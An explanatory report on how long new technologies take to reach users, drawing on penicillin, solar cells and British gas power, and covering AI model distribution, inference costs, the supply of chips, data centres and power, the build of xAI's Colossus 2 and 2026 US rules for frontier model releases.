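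Suppose the first unit costs $1,000 and the learning rate is 20 percent. The second unit then costs $800, the fourth $640 and the eighth $512. The cost reaches $100 after about 1,300 units, but it takes about 1.6 million to reach $10. If most buyers will pay only $10, the company has to find customers who will pay more for the first 1.6 million units or sell them at a loss. Solar cell makers had this problem for decades.

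Each doubling of total production takes longer than the last unless annual output grows. A factory that makes 1,000 units a year doubles its total in the second year, but needs two more years for the next doubling and four more for the one after that.

The usual explanation for the experience curve is that companies learn by producing and use what they learn to improve the product, as *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) sets out. The costs of Ford's Model T followed the curve quite well. But when output grows by a steady percentage each year, a cost that falls with every doubling of output also falls by a steady percentage each year. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) explains that the two patterns are then hard to tell apart. The distinction matters for estimating a lag, because a company can gain experience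 faster by producing more, but it cannot speed up improvements that come from elsewhere.

### Penicillin

On September 3, 1928, Alexander Fleming returned to his London laboratory from a holiday and found that a mold had killed the bacteria around it on a culture dish. His assistants could not isolate the active substance, penicillin, which broke down easily. Fleming's 1929 paper barely mentioned medical uses, according to the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*. Over the next decade, a few other scientists tried and failed to purify penicillin.

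Explanations for this idle decade differ. The University of Oxford's *The Discovery of Penicillin* suggests that penicillin's instability put people off, while the National WWII Museum's *Penicillin fact sheet* (2017) attributes the delay to a lack of technology and funding. Gaynes (2017), in *The Discovery of Penicillin*, adds that interest in antibacterial drugs had waned by the early 1930s because the search had produced so little. The success of the sulfa drugs later in the decade revived that interest.

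Lack of effort was probably a large part of the problem. Howard Florey and Ernst Chain began work on penicillin at Oxford in 1939, and by March 1940 their team had enough impure penicillin to test on animals. One of the main steps was simple. Their colleague Norman Heatley found that penicillin moved from water into a solvent when the liquid was acidic, and back into water when it was alkaline. But the team also relied on freeze-drying, a recent technique, so an equally determined group in 1930 might have taken longer.

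On May 25, 1940, Florey infected eight mice with deadly bacteria and gave penicillin to four of them. By early the next morning, the four untreated mice were dead and the treated ones were alive. The next obstacle was production. A person weighs about 3,000 times as much as a mouse, and the Oxford team needed up to 500 liters of mold liquid a week for its trials. They grew the mold in baths, bedpans and milk churns. In February 1941 they treated a policeman, Albert Alexander, for a severe infection. He began to recover, but the team could not make enough penicillin to continue his treatment, and he died.

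British drug companies were busy with war work, so Florey and Heatley went to the United States in the summer of 1941. At a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, Andrew Moyer found that adding corn-steep liquor, a by-product of processing corn, raised the yield of penicillin tenfold.

The mold still grew only on the surface of the liquid, so making more penicillin meant filling more trays. Growing it throughout a deep tank would be far more efficient, but Fleming's strain produced only traces of penicillin that way. The laboratory tested molds from around the world and found the best one on a cantaloupe from a Peoria fruit market. Other researchers then used X-rays and ultraviolet light to create mutants that produced more.

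Growing the mold in deep tanks caused problems that trays did not. The mold needed air, but bubbling air through the corn-steep liquor made it foam badly until the drug company Squibb found a chemical to prevent this. Engineers had to design new cooling and stirring equipment. Purification could destroy up to two-thirds of the penicillin.

Pfizer started a pilot plant for penicillin with a 2,000-gallon tank in August 1943. It bought an ice factory in Brooklyn the next month, fitted it with fourteen much larger tanks and opened it on March 1, 1944. The company had an unusual head start because it had made citric acid from mold since 1919, as *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History* recounts.

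American penicillin output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to 1,663 billion in 1944 and more than 6,800 billion in 1945. One patient needed about a million units, so the 1943 output could have treated about 21,000 people and the 1945 output nearly seven million. Gaynes writes that supplies met the needs of the Allied forces by September 1943, which is hard to reconcile with that year's small output. The government controlled distribution and gave priority to the military, while a committee chairman, Chester Keefer, decided which civilians could have the drug. On March 15, 1945, penicillin went on sale in American pharmacies. Existing wholesalers and pharmacies could handle it, so distribution added little delay once there was enough.

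| Period | What happened | Main reason for the time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 1928 to 1929 | Fleming discovers penicillin and his assistants fail to purify it | Research |
| 1929 to 1939 | A few scientists try to purify it and give up | Lack of interest and funds, and an unsolved research problem |
| 1939 to early 1941 | The Oxford team purifies it and tests it on mice and people | Research, then production |
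| Mid-1941 to March 1944 | American laboratories and companies raise yields and develop deep tanks | Production |
| March 1944 to March 1945 | Output grows and the military takes most of it | Production and rationing |

Sixteen and a half years passed between the discovery of penicillin and its sale in pharmacies, though the American government was already buying it in 1943, about fifteen years after the discovery. Production was the main obstacle for about four of those years, and lack of interest and money explains a good part of the ten before Oxford took up the work.

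Four years is probably short for a new kind of factory, because the war removed many of the usual obstacles. More than twenty companies shared their methods, as *Alexander Fleming* describes, and the US government gave them priority for building materials and paid for six of the plants. *Athena's Birth*, by Agarwal, Moeen and Shah, also stresses that companies, universities and government agencies freely exchanged findings. Rival companies would have had less reason to do this in peacetime.

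Still, a Dutch yeast company learned to make penicillin on its own under German occupation. It received mold samples in January 1944, was growing penicillin in milk bottles by July and began selling it in January 1946. An adviser helped its scientists by passing them a Swiss journal article that described the Allies' methods. Their speed suggests a company with the right experience could start small-scale production within months once it wanted to.

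The price of penicillin also fell, from $20 per 100,000 units in 1943 to less than ten cents in 1949, which took a typical treatment from about $200 to under $1. Cumulative output doubled 13 to 15 times over those years, assuming that output from 1946 to 1948 was between the 1945 and 1949 levels. The price therefore fell by about a third with each doubling, a figure known as the learning rate. Much of the drop came from better molds and the switch to tanks rather than from workers repeating the same process, so the learning rate doesn't explain why the price fell.

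If penicillin had needed no factory, it might have reached patients up to four years sooner, but it would still have sat idle for a decade. Free copying would have helped the solar cell much more, because its main obstacle was price.

### Copying a model

Training a large AI model can cost a great deal, but it produces a file of numbers, the model's weights. DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, takes up roughly 700 gigabytes. Copying a file that size over a connection that carries ten gigabits a second takes less than ten minutes. The thousandth copy works as well as the first and costs no more to make. So the developer needs no tooling, has no defective copies to throw away, and doesn't need production experience to bring costs down, because copying is cheap from the start.

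Most people who use AI do so through an app or a web page, without receiving a copy of the weights. A computer in a data center runs the model and sends the answer back over the internet. The company can improve the product for all its users at once by replacing the model in the data center.

AI software can be distributed quickly partly because factories had already made billions of phones and computers, and telecommunications companies had spent decades building networks. If ChatGPT had appeared in 1981, most households would have needed to buy a computer to use it. Anthropic (2025) attributes AI's fast adoption partly to its ability to run on existing digital infrastructure, and partly to the fact that people can use it by typing or speaking, without special training.

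### How quickly people adopted AI

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*. In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported a total of 1.2 billion weekly users, which may include people who use its other products. No manufacturer could have made a new device for that many people in under four years. The figures come from OpenAI and count anyone who uses the product at least once in a week.

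Surveys allow a comparison with older technologies. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) found that 39 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, in late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release. The 2026 version raised the figure to 45 percent. They modeled their questions on a government survey that had asked about computers since 1984. Three years after IBM released its PC in 1981, 20 percent used personal computers, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* (2025). Anthropic reports that the internet took about five years to reach the level of use that AI reached in two.

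Counting both technologies from their first sales, in 1974 and 2020, would make the computer look slower still, at ten years against AI's four.

AI's lead over the computer is much smaller at work. About 27 percent of employed Americans used generative AI for their jobs in 2024, while 25 percent used a computer at work in 1984. Bick and colleagues suggest that AI spread faster outside work because a computer was expensive and the internet required a modem and a subscription, whereas ChatGPT was free or cheap. Employers paid for the computers at work, so cost was less of an obstacle for workers. If so, easy distribution explains much of AI's lead at home but gives it less of an advantage in offices, where other obstacles matter more.

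Adoption of generative AI has kept growing. The St. Louis Fed's *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* puts it at 54.6 percent of American adults under 65, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* gives 62 percent in May 2026. Only about a quarter of those users used it every day, however, so fast distribution is weak evidence of how much people will use a product. Estimates also depend heavily on the method. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives the United States only 28.3 percent in its ranking of countries.

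### What an answer costs

Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit. For a program that runs on the buyer's computer, it is close to zero, since the buyer's machine does the work and the buyer pays for the electricity. Copying an AI model is also nearly free, but running one, known as inference, is not. The developer needs expensive chips to produce every answer, and a chip working on one request has less capacity for others.

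Developers usually charge by the token, a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it charged software developers $1.25 per million tokens of input and $10 per million tokens of output. Newer models have their own prices, but the calculation is the same. The token counts below are illustrative:

| Use | Input tokens | Output tokens | Price | Uses that $20 would buy |
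|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 1,000 | 500 | 0.6 cents | 3,200 |
| Answer after long reasoning | 1,000 | 5,500 | 5.6 cents | 355 |
| Long task by an agent | 2 million | 100,000 | $3.50 | 5 |

An agent uses so many input tokens because it rereads its instructions and earlier work at each step. OpenAI gives a discount on text the model has recently processed, so the actual price of the agent's task would be lower.

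OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower than these prices, and electricity is a small part of it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about 0.003 cents, or half a percent of the price of the short answer above. Most of the rest of the price pays for chips, data centers, staff and profit.

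If 1.2 billion users each asked for twenty short answers a week at these prices, the bill would be $150 million a week, or nearly $8 billion a year. Free users often get cheaper models, so the real figure could be much lower, but it would still grow with every question. A company selling ordinary software can spread its development costs over more users and pay very little extra to serve them. Online services such as email are in between, because they also run on the company's computers but usually need much less computation per request than AI does.

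The cost per answer also affects whether AI can replace workers. In the earlier break-even example, a machine did a $20 task for $1, and each error cost $1,000. If the machine cost $3.50 instead, the highest error rate at which it would still save money would fall only from 2.9 percent to about 2.7 percent. But running it five times to get one good result would cost $17.50, which would use up nearly all the savings. For a task that takes $2 of labor, even one attempt would cost more than the worker.

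The unit cost of AI rarely delays the first sale, but it limits how much use a company can offer afterward. Serving many more users, or giving each of them agents that work for hours, requires more computing capacity, which can take years to build. Models small enough to run on a phone don't use the company's capacity, but they are less capable than the largest models.

### Robots and other machines

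AI that acts in the physical world still has to go through the manufacturing stage. Waymo can copy its driving software to a new car in moments, but its planned expansion by the end of 2027 requires about 16,000 more cars fitted with sensors and computers. By comparison, OpenAI's software gained several hundred million users in less than a year.

Industrial robots have spread slowly. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) cites a finding by the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues that only 45 percent of American manufacturing workers were exposed to robotics in 2016 to 2018, about 50 years after the first major advances. Robots also had to become useful for more kinds of work, so manufacturing them was not the only cause of the delay. Stanford HAI reports that companies worldwide installed about as many industrial robots in 2024 as in 2023, and that installations fell in the United States,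 Germany and Italy.

The learning curve applies fully to robots. Suppose a company has built 1,000 robots, each robot now costs $100,000 to make, and the learning rate is 20 percent. To cut the cost to $25,000, the company would have to build about 74,000 in total. Better AI could shorten this process by making each robot useful enough to sell at a higher price, and a software update can improve robots that customers already own. But the company would still need factories and suppliers to make the other 73,000.

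## Chip factories, data centers and power supply for AI

Copying a model takes minutes, but running the copies requires chips, data centers and electricity. Lead times range from under a year for some electrical equipment to seven years for a grid connection in the busiest places. Even so, the world's computing capacity for AI more than doubles every year.

Engineers usually measure the size of a data center by its power. A gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts (MW), enough for about 750,000 American homes, according to Fortune (2026). IT power is what the computers themselves use. Facility power also includes cooling and other equipment, and Epoch AI estimates that it is about 1.3 times IT power.

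### From the chip factory to the finished chip

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024, about three and a half years later. Its factory in Kumamoto, Japan, took about two years and eight months. A chip factory needs an extremely clean building and hundreds of specialized machines, and engineers then spend months raising the yield, the share of chips that work. Even after that, a wafer (the silicon disk on which a factory makes chips) takes about three months to pass through all the processing steps, so a factory with spare capacity cannot deliver extra chips immediately.

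The most specialized of the machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print the smallest patterns on the wafer. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them, and it has usually quoted lead times of 12 to 18 months. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, some of which only one supplier can make. A chip maker can order the machines while the building is still going up, so the wait need not lengthen the project. But ASML sold only 44 in 2024, which limits how many factories can open at once.

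AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Buyers wait one to two years for high-end memory, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of work by the International Energy Agency (IEA). Three companies make most of it, and demand rose faster than they could add production lines. In April 2026 the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* described a shortage that had developed over the previous six months and would probably last until at least the end of 2027.

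Advanced packaging joins the processor and its memory on a single base with very fine wiring. In September 2023 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, expected the company to need about a year and a half to catch up with demand. TSMC roughly doubled its packaging capacity in 2024 and again in 2025, but demand grew too. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) still listed advanced packaging among the bottlenecks in June 2026.

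### The building and its electricity

Constructing a data center is one of the faster steps. *SpaceX Has Two AI Compute Stories; Only One Generates Revenue* (Friedman, 2026) cites an industry norm of about two years for a new 100 MW data center. Among the very large American sites that Epoch AI tracks, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power ranges from one year to 3.6 years. After the roof is on, crews still need to install racks, cooling and network cables, which Epoch AI assumes takes 150 days when it has no better evidence.

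Transformers change the voltage of electricity on its way to the computers. In the second quarter of 2025, buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a power transformer and 143 weeks for the kind that connects a power station to the grid, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap*. They waited 44 weeks for switchgear, the switches and circuit breakers that control and protect the supply.

Later estimates of the wait for transformers vary. pv magazine (2026) reported in May that PwC analysts put it at up to four years for high-capacity units. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 for the largest. The estimates differ partly because PwC gives a maximum and Rystad gives minimums.

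Large transformers take so long because manufacturers design each one for a particular project and test it individually, according to CWIEME Berlin, an industry trade fair. Demand has also grown faster than production. Power Magazine reports that since 2019 it has risen 274 percent for power-station transformers and 116 percent for substation transformers. Waits can shorten once supply catches up. The wait for the smaller transformers that serve local networks peaked at over 100 weeks in 2023 and has since fallen.

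Connecting to the electricity grid can take the longest. Data center companies typically ask for power within two years, Fortune reports, but developers in some American regions wait up to seven, according to *Large Load Reform* by Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist. In northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, the average wait for a 100 MW connection is seven years, according to the trade magazine Electrical Contractor.

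Before connecting a large customer, the grid operator has to study whether the network can carry the extra load, and may then have to build new lines and substations. Majkut and colleagues explain that operators designed these studies mostly for new power stations and gradual growth in demand, whereas developers can now request a gigawatt for a single data center. The queue of connection requests in Texas had reached about 410 GW by April 2026, nearly five times the state grid's record peak demand. Developers will never build much of that, but operators still have to deal with the requests.

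A company that generates its own electricity avoids the queue but needs generators, and the IEA puts the lead time for gas turbines at five years. GE Vernova is one of the few companies that make large gas turbines. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that the company's backlog was 116 GW in July 2026, up from 100 GW three months earlier, and that it was taking reservations for delivery in 2031. Worldwide orders for gas turbines rose 70 percent in 2025. Manufacturers are wary of building many new factories for a boom that might end, and so far they mostly plan modest expansions of existing ones.

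| Step | Lead time | Date of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | About 2.7 to 3.5 years | Factories that opened in 2024 | TSMC's construction dates |
| Extreme ultraviolet machine | 12 to 18 months | Recent years | ASML |
| High-end memory | 1 to 2 years | 2026 | *The IEA Weighs in* |
| Advanced packaging | About 18 months | 2023 | TSMC |
| Data center, to 1 GW | 1 to 3.6 years | Late 2025 | Epoch AI |
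| Large transformer | 2 to 3 years | 2026 | *The IEA Weighs in* |
| Switchgear | 44 weeks | Mid-2025 | Wood Mackenzie |
| Grid connection | Up to 7 years | 2026 | Majkut and colleagues |
| Large gas turbine | 5 years | 2026 | *The IEA Weighs in* |

### How Colossus 2 went up in sixteen months

Companies overlap these steps, so the time a site takes depends on its critical path, the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another. For an ordinary site in a crowded region, that is usually the grid connection. Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, shows how much time a company can save by avoiding it.

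The site belongs to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which merged into SpaceX in February 2026. xAI had already built a smaller data center in the city, Colossus 1, in 122 days, and took only 19 of those days to get from the first rack of chips to the first training run, according to Lockwood. The dates and power estimates for Colossus 2 below come mostly from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), which relies on satellite images and company filings. Other details come from Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou's *xAI's Colossus 2* (2025) and Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*.

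| Date | Building and cooling | Power supply | IT power in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to March 2025 | Crews start clearing land, and xAI buys an existing warehouse | None | 0 |
| Summer 2025 | Cooling for about 200 MW in place by August 22 | xAI buys a former power plant site in Mississippi and brings in 18 temporary turbines | 0 |
| September 8, 2025 | Slightly more cooling | Batteries connected, several turbines not fully connected | 0 |
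| October 19, 2025 | First group of chips running | Turbines connected | 239 MW |
| April 6, 2026 | Second group running, cooling for another building begun | More temporary turbines arriving | 490 MW |
| June 15, 2026 | Third building's roof half finished | About 1.3 GW of temporary turbines by mid-May | 946 MW |
| February 2027 (projected) | Third building finished | Enough for the whole site | 1,531 MW |

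xAI took just under eight months to get from clearing land to running the first chips, and about fifteen and a half to reach 946 MW. SpaceX gives only 91 days for the first group of chips, presumably because it starts counting later. Ontiveros and colleagues say that xAI did in six months what took 15 at a rival site for OpenAI, but they stop counting when the cooling was in place.

xAI installed chips, cooling and power at the same time. Some racks were in the building by July 2025 and enough cooling was there by late August, but the turbines were still not fully connected in early September. Power was therefore probably the last step, at least for the six weeks before October 19, although satellite images cannot show how many chips were ready inside. During the next phase, xAI was still adding both cooling and turbines as more chips came on, and it's hard to tell which one held up the other.

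The company saved construction time by buying a warehouse built in 2023. For power, it rented turbines small enough to move on trailers and put them just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators allowed it to run them for up to a year without a permit. In May 2026 Colossus 2 still had no grid supply, although the Memphis utility had been studying options for supplying between 260 MW and 1.1 GW a year earlier.

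The IEA calculates that reliable on-site gas power requires 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data center uses, because turbines break down and need maintenance. If Colossus 2 drew 1.3 times its IT power, it would have needed about 1.2 GW in June, only slightly less than the 1.3 GW of turbines on the site a month earlier. By the IEA's calculation, it should have had 1.6 to 2.1 GW of turbines.

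xAI could still face much of the delay it avoided if it has to shut down the turbines. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI for running them without the permits it says federal law requires. xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without the turbines. *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX's Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* (Ireland, 2026) reports that a federal court refused to dismiss the case. According to *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the judge held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under the state's air-quality plan but has not decided whether the company broke the law.

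Other companies cannot all rent turbines as xAI did. In 2025 the main rental company, Solaris, owned about 600 MW of turbines, of which about 400 MW already served xAI. xAI also accounted for two-thirds of Solaris's orders. The IEA doubts that on-site generation is generally a faster way for data centers to get power while turbines are scarce.

### How capacity can outgrow the factories

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is growth of about 2.5 times a year, down from roughly six times in 2023. Sales have grown this fast even though a chip factory takes three years to build.

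The explanation is that long projects overlap. Suppose every project takes *T* years, and companies start *s(t)* units of capacity in year *t*. The capacity they finish in that year is

*f(t) = s(t − T)*

If the capacity that companies start building grows by a factor *g* every year and each project takes *T* years, the capacity they finish grows by the same factor, *T* years later. A long lead time therefore delays growth without slowing it, provided that companies started enough projects in the past.

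A long lead time does make growth much harder to plan. If capacity takes *T* years to build, companies that want to keep growing by a factor of *g* each year must start *g*ᵀ units for every unit they finish in the same year. The table gives this ratio for two growth rates. The first is that of computing power sold, and the second is roughly that of electricity use by AI data centers, which the IEA found rose 50 percent in 2025.

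| Lead time | At 2.5 times a year | At 1.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 years | 6.3 | 2.3 |
| 3 years | 15.6 | 3.4 |
| 5 years | 98 | 7.6 |

A chip maker with a three-year lead time would have to start almost sixteen times as much capacity as it was finishing, while only guessing at future demand. Few would take that risk, which helps explain why the equipment with the longest lead times runs short when demand grows unexpectedly.

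Computing power has still grown quickly because it does not depend only on new factories. TSMC can give AI customers production lines that used to make phone chips. Newer chips are also more powerful. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that the total computing power of the chips shipped doubled. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so electricity use does not have to grow as fast as computing power.

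Capacity for running AI agents has grown faster than total computing power, by 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026 compared with 2.6 times. Agents reread a lot of text at every step, and newer chips with faster memory are much better at this. Better training methods also get more out of the same chips, as described in the section on research.

Construction of large data centers overlaps in the same way. The record for the most computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, but different companies have held it, and each record-setting site had already been under construction for some time. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI and its partners were building at seven sites at once in April 2026.

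This does not guarantee that growth will continue. Much of the 2023 surge came from a new Nvidia chip, the H100, that existing factories could make. Their spare production can go to AI only once, so later growth depends more on factories that companies ordered after ChatGPT appeared. That may partly explain why growth slowed from sixfold a year to 2.5-fold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and could just be a lull before the next generation of chips.

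### Whether construction delays the first useful system

The delays described so far could postpone the first AI system able to do a job such as an office worker's, or they could limit how many people can use that system once it exists. The first effect looks much weaker than the second.

Existing data centers are already very large compared with what it takes to train one model. Colossus 2 has the computing power of about 1.1 million H100 chips, each of which can do about 10¹⁵ training operations per second. If training runs at a third of that speed, the site could do 10²⁶ operations in a little over three days. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train. Other sites of similar size exist or are close to opening.

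A developer with a promising system could also rent more computing power from others, even if the world's total supply didn't grow. The leading laboratories use only a minority of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity at the two Colossus sites.

On the other side, Friedman argues from the same deal that Anthropic pays a competitor this much because it has no better option. A training run also uses only a small part of a developer's computing power, since researchers run many experiments before it. Kaplan describes computing power as a vital resource for research, which suggests that experiments limit progress. If they do, a shortage of chips slows the research itself.

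The first useful system might also need much more training. If it took 10²⁸ operations, a hundred times as many, Colossus 2 would need more than ten months, and a developer would probably prefer to wait for a bigger site. At the current pace, a site ten times as large would appear in about two years, so the extra training would add a few years at most.

A developer also cannot keep renting a larger share of the world's chips indefinitely. Suppose it has a tenth of the world's AI computing power and quadruples that amount every year, roughly OpenAI's pace in 2024 and 2025, while the world total grows 2.6-fold a year. It would need the entire world total after a little over five years, so its growth would have to slow to the industry's rate well before then.

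Construction time has probably delayed the first useful system by months so far, mostly by slowing experiments. The delay would reach years only if that system needed far more computation than today's models.

### Whether construction limits use across the economy

Widespread use of AI requires enough computing power to serve all users at once. The amount depends on how many chips it would take to do one person's job, which nobody knows.

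Suppose one H100, or the equivalent in newer chips, can do an office worker's job at the same speed. A chip can run 168 hours a week and a worker works about 40, so one chip does the work of about 4.2 workers. Matching the hours of all of the roughly 160 million employed Americans would take about 38 million such chips, which would need about 42 GW at the efficiency of Colossus 2.

This is a lot, but not out of reach. Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. The electricity needed would be about 370 terawatt-hours a year (a terawatt-hour is a thousand gigawatts for an hour). The IEA expects electricity use by the world's data centers to rise by more than that, from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030.

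If the job took ten chips instead of one, it would need 420 GW, nearly as much electricity as the United States uses now. No forecast puts data centers near that by 2030. If it took a tenth of a chip, 4 GW would be enough, and the limit would hardly matter. Estimates of AI's economic effect by 2030 therefore probably depend more on how efficiently it does the work than on how quickly anyone can build chip factories, data centers and power supply.

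When computing power is scarce, its price rises, and companies use it first where labor is expensive. During a shortage, AI could spread through law and software while people kept doing low-paid office work for years longer. The limit is mostly on new capacity, since agents can use existing chips at night, when people send fewer requests.

### Forecasts of a ceiling before 2030

Shortages of power or chips have so far made AI's growth slower and more expensive, but have not stopped it. Several forecasters have expected such a shortage to stop it before 2030.

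In April 2025 the IEA warned that grid problems could delay up to 20 percent of planned data center projects, according to Data Center Frontier's *New IEA Report Contrasts Energy Bottlenecks with Opportunities for AI*. Data centers' electricity use grew 17 percent that year, about as the agency had projected. A year later the agency barely changed its 2030 forecast, although the largest technology companies were about to raise their investment by another 75 percent. It concluded that bottlenecks had made faster growth less likely in the next few years, but that there could be more growth after 2030, once new factories open.

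Very large sites have arrived sooner than forecasts made several years ahead suggested, but slightly later than those made a few months ahead. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI were discussing data center campuses of 1 to 5 GW as a prospect for 2030. Colossus 2 passed 1 GW of facility power between April and June 2026, a little later than the February 2026 date that Epoch AI had forecast in late 2025.

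The supply of some equipment before 2030 is already partly fixed. A company that reserves a large GE Vernova turbine now will not receive it until 2031, so nearly all the large turbines running by 2030 will be ones already ordered. The IEA expects on-site gas to power 15 to 27 GW of data centers by 2030, about as much as 12 to 22 sites the size of Colossus 2. Developers have proposed far more. Kauf counts 47 GW of such projects in the United States alone, but crews had started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of them.

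Suppliers are responding, but slowly. Rystad Energy expects manufacturers to open nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes of new transformer capacity in 2026 (a volt-ampere is roughly a watt). GE Vernova's turbine orders had slowed by November but were still strong, according to Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders*. Grid operators could also connect some data centers sooner if the centers agreed to use less power when electricity is short. Only a few operators have rules for this, and Majkut and colleagues expect reform to take several years.

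Money could limit growth before any of these do. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course in June 2026 to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or spend their reserves. If investors lost confidence, companies would cancel orders. Capacity would keep growing for a year or two as existing projects finished, and then growth would slow sharply. Making up for the factories and turbines that had not been ordered would take years.

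## Regulation and safety testing

Regulation can keep a finished product off the market even when its maker could supply it quickly. Most software can be sold without prior approval, and until 2026 so could nearly all AI models. In June 2026 the US government began to intervene in model releases, and the resulting delays have so far lasted days or weeks. AI that diagnoses patients or drives cars needs the same kinds of approval as other products in those fields, which takes months or years.

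### How approval adds time

The maker of a product has to gather evidence that it is safe or that it works, and a regulator has to review the evidence. If the regulator is not convinced, the maker has to gather more.

Careful makers test their products anyway, so regulation accounts for only part of the time spent on testing and approval. Suppose a company runs 12 months of trials to satisfy a regulator but would have run eight months without one. The review takes ten months, and one applicant in five then has to run six more months of trials and go through a second ten-month review. On average, approval takes about 25 months, 17 more than the company would have spent on testing without the regulator. Applicants that need a second review wait 38 months, and a company that can't tell in advance whether it will be one of them has to budget for the longer wait.

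Gathering the extra evidence can be quick. By 2003 First Solar, an American company, had shown that its thin-film solar panels were ready to sell. The next year the US Department of Energy paid for independent studies of the panels' emissions and recyclability. The studies helped First Solar meet Germany's requirements, and it entered the German market the same year (Geocaris and Wuorenmaa, 2022, *What Is the Recipe for First Commercial Success for Clean Energy Technologies*).

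Testing and regulation take longest for new drugs. In the decade to 2020, a drug took an average of 10.5 years to get from its first human trial to American approval, according to the biotechnology trade group BIO. Trials took about 9.2 of those years and the regulatory stage 1.3, so an instant decision would have saved only an eighth of the time. Makers would presumably run shorter or smaller trials if nobody required them, but they would still need to find out whether a drug works. Only about 8 percent of the drugs that enter trials win approval. Drugs found with AI still have to go through trials, and one of them, rentosertib, is going through the usual ones now.

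### Gas power in Britain

Britain got its first large combined-cycle gas plants in about 1990, 20 years after Japan and France, partly because of a European restriction on gas power that began in February 1975. *Council Directive of 18 March 1991 revoking Directive 75/404/EEC* (Council of the European Communities, 1991) formally ended the restriction, though Gross and colleagues use 1990 as the end date. Governments wanted to save gas for other purposes, and Britain reserved it for heating and industry, according to the energy history project Stories of Change.

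The restriction was looser than a ban. Hansard (1988), the record of British parliamentary debates, records the minister Viscount Davidson explaining that power stations below 10 megawatts were exempt and that the energy secretary would consider each larger one on its merits. A company could therefore apply for a larger station but could not count on permission.

After the restriction ended, gas power took five years to reach widespread use, from 1990 to 1995. Wind power in Denmark and solar power in Germany each took 18 years, and nuclear power in France took 21. By 1997 gas produced 31 percent of the electricity from power stations in England and Wales, and coal produced 34 percent, according to the regulator, the Director General of Electricity Supply.

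The restriction probably cost Britain less than 15 years. Britain also built no large plant between 1970 and 1975, before the restriction existed. It privatized its electricity industry at about the time the restriction ended, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed to the boom. Cocroft, in *Combined Cycle Gas Turbine Power Stations*, links the boom to new companies that wanted generating capacity quickly.

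Britain may also have made up some of the lost time later. If gas had started there in 1975 and taken 18 to 21 years, like the other three technologies, it would have reached widespread use between 1993 and 1996. It did so in 1995. The comparison is crude, because gas plants are cheap and quick to build. But other countries kept developing the technology while Britain waited, and British companies could buy the improved version.

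Manufacturers could not have shortened the restriction by testing their turbines, because safety was not the reason for it. The same was true when the British government put five power stations on hold in 1998 while it reformed the electricity market. NS Energy reported that the government cleared the way for them about two years later. A delay of this kind consists only of waiting for a government to lift the restriction.

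### The rules for AI models

American law does not require developers to get approval before they release a general-purpose AI model. President Trump's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs federal agencies to design a voluntary framework instead. The National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on tests of their hacking abilities. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The public could wait more than 30 days, because the order doesn't limit how long those partners can have the model before its public release. The order also states that nothing in the relevant section authorizes mandatory licensing.

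The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules. The period adds little time if the government tests a model while the developer is still testing it. Anthropic worked this way before it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its staff, outside firms and the American and British governments spent thousands of hours trying to get past the model's safeguards.

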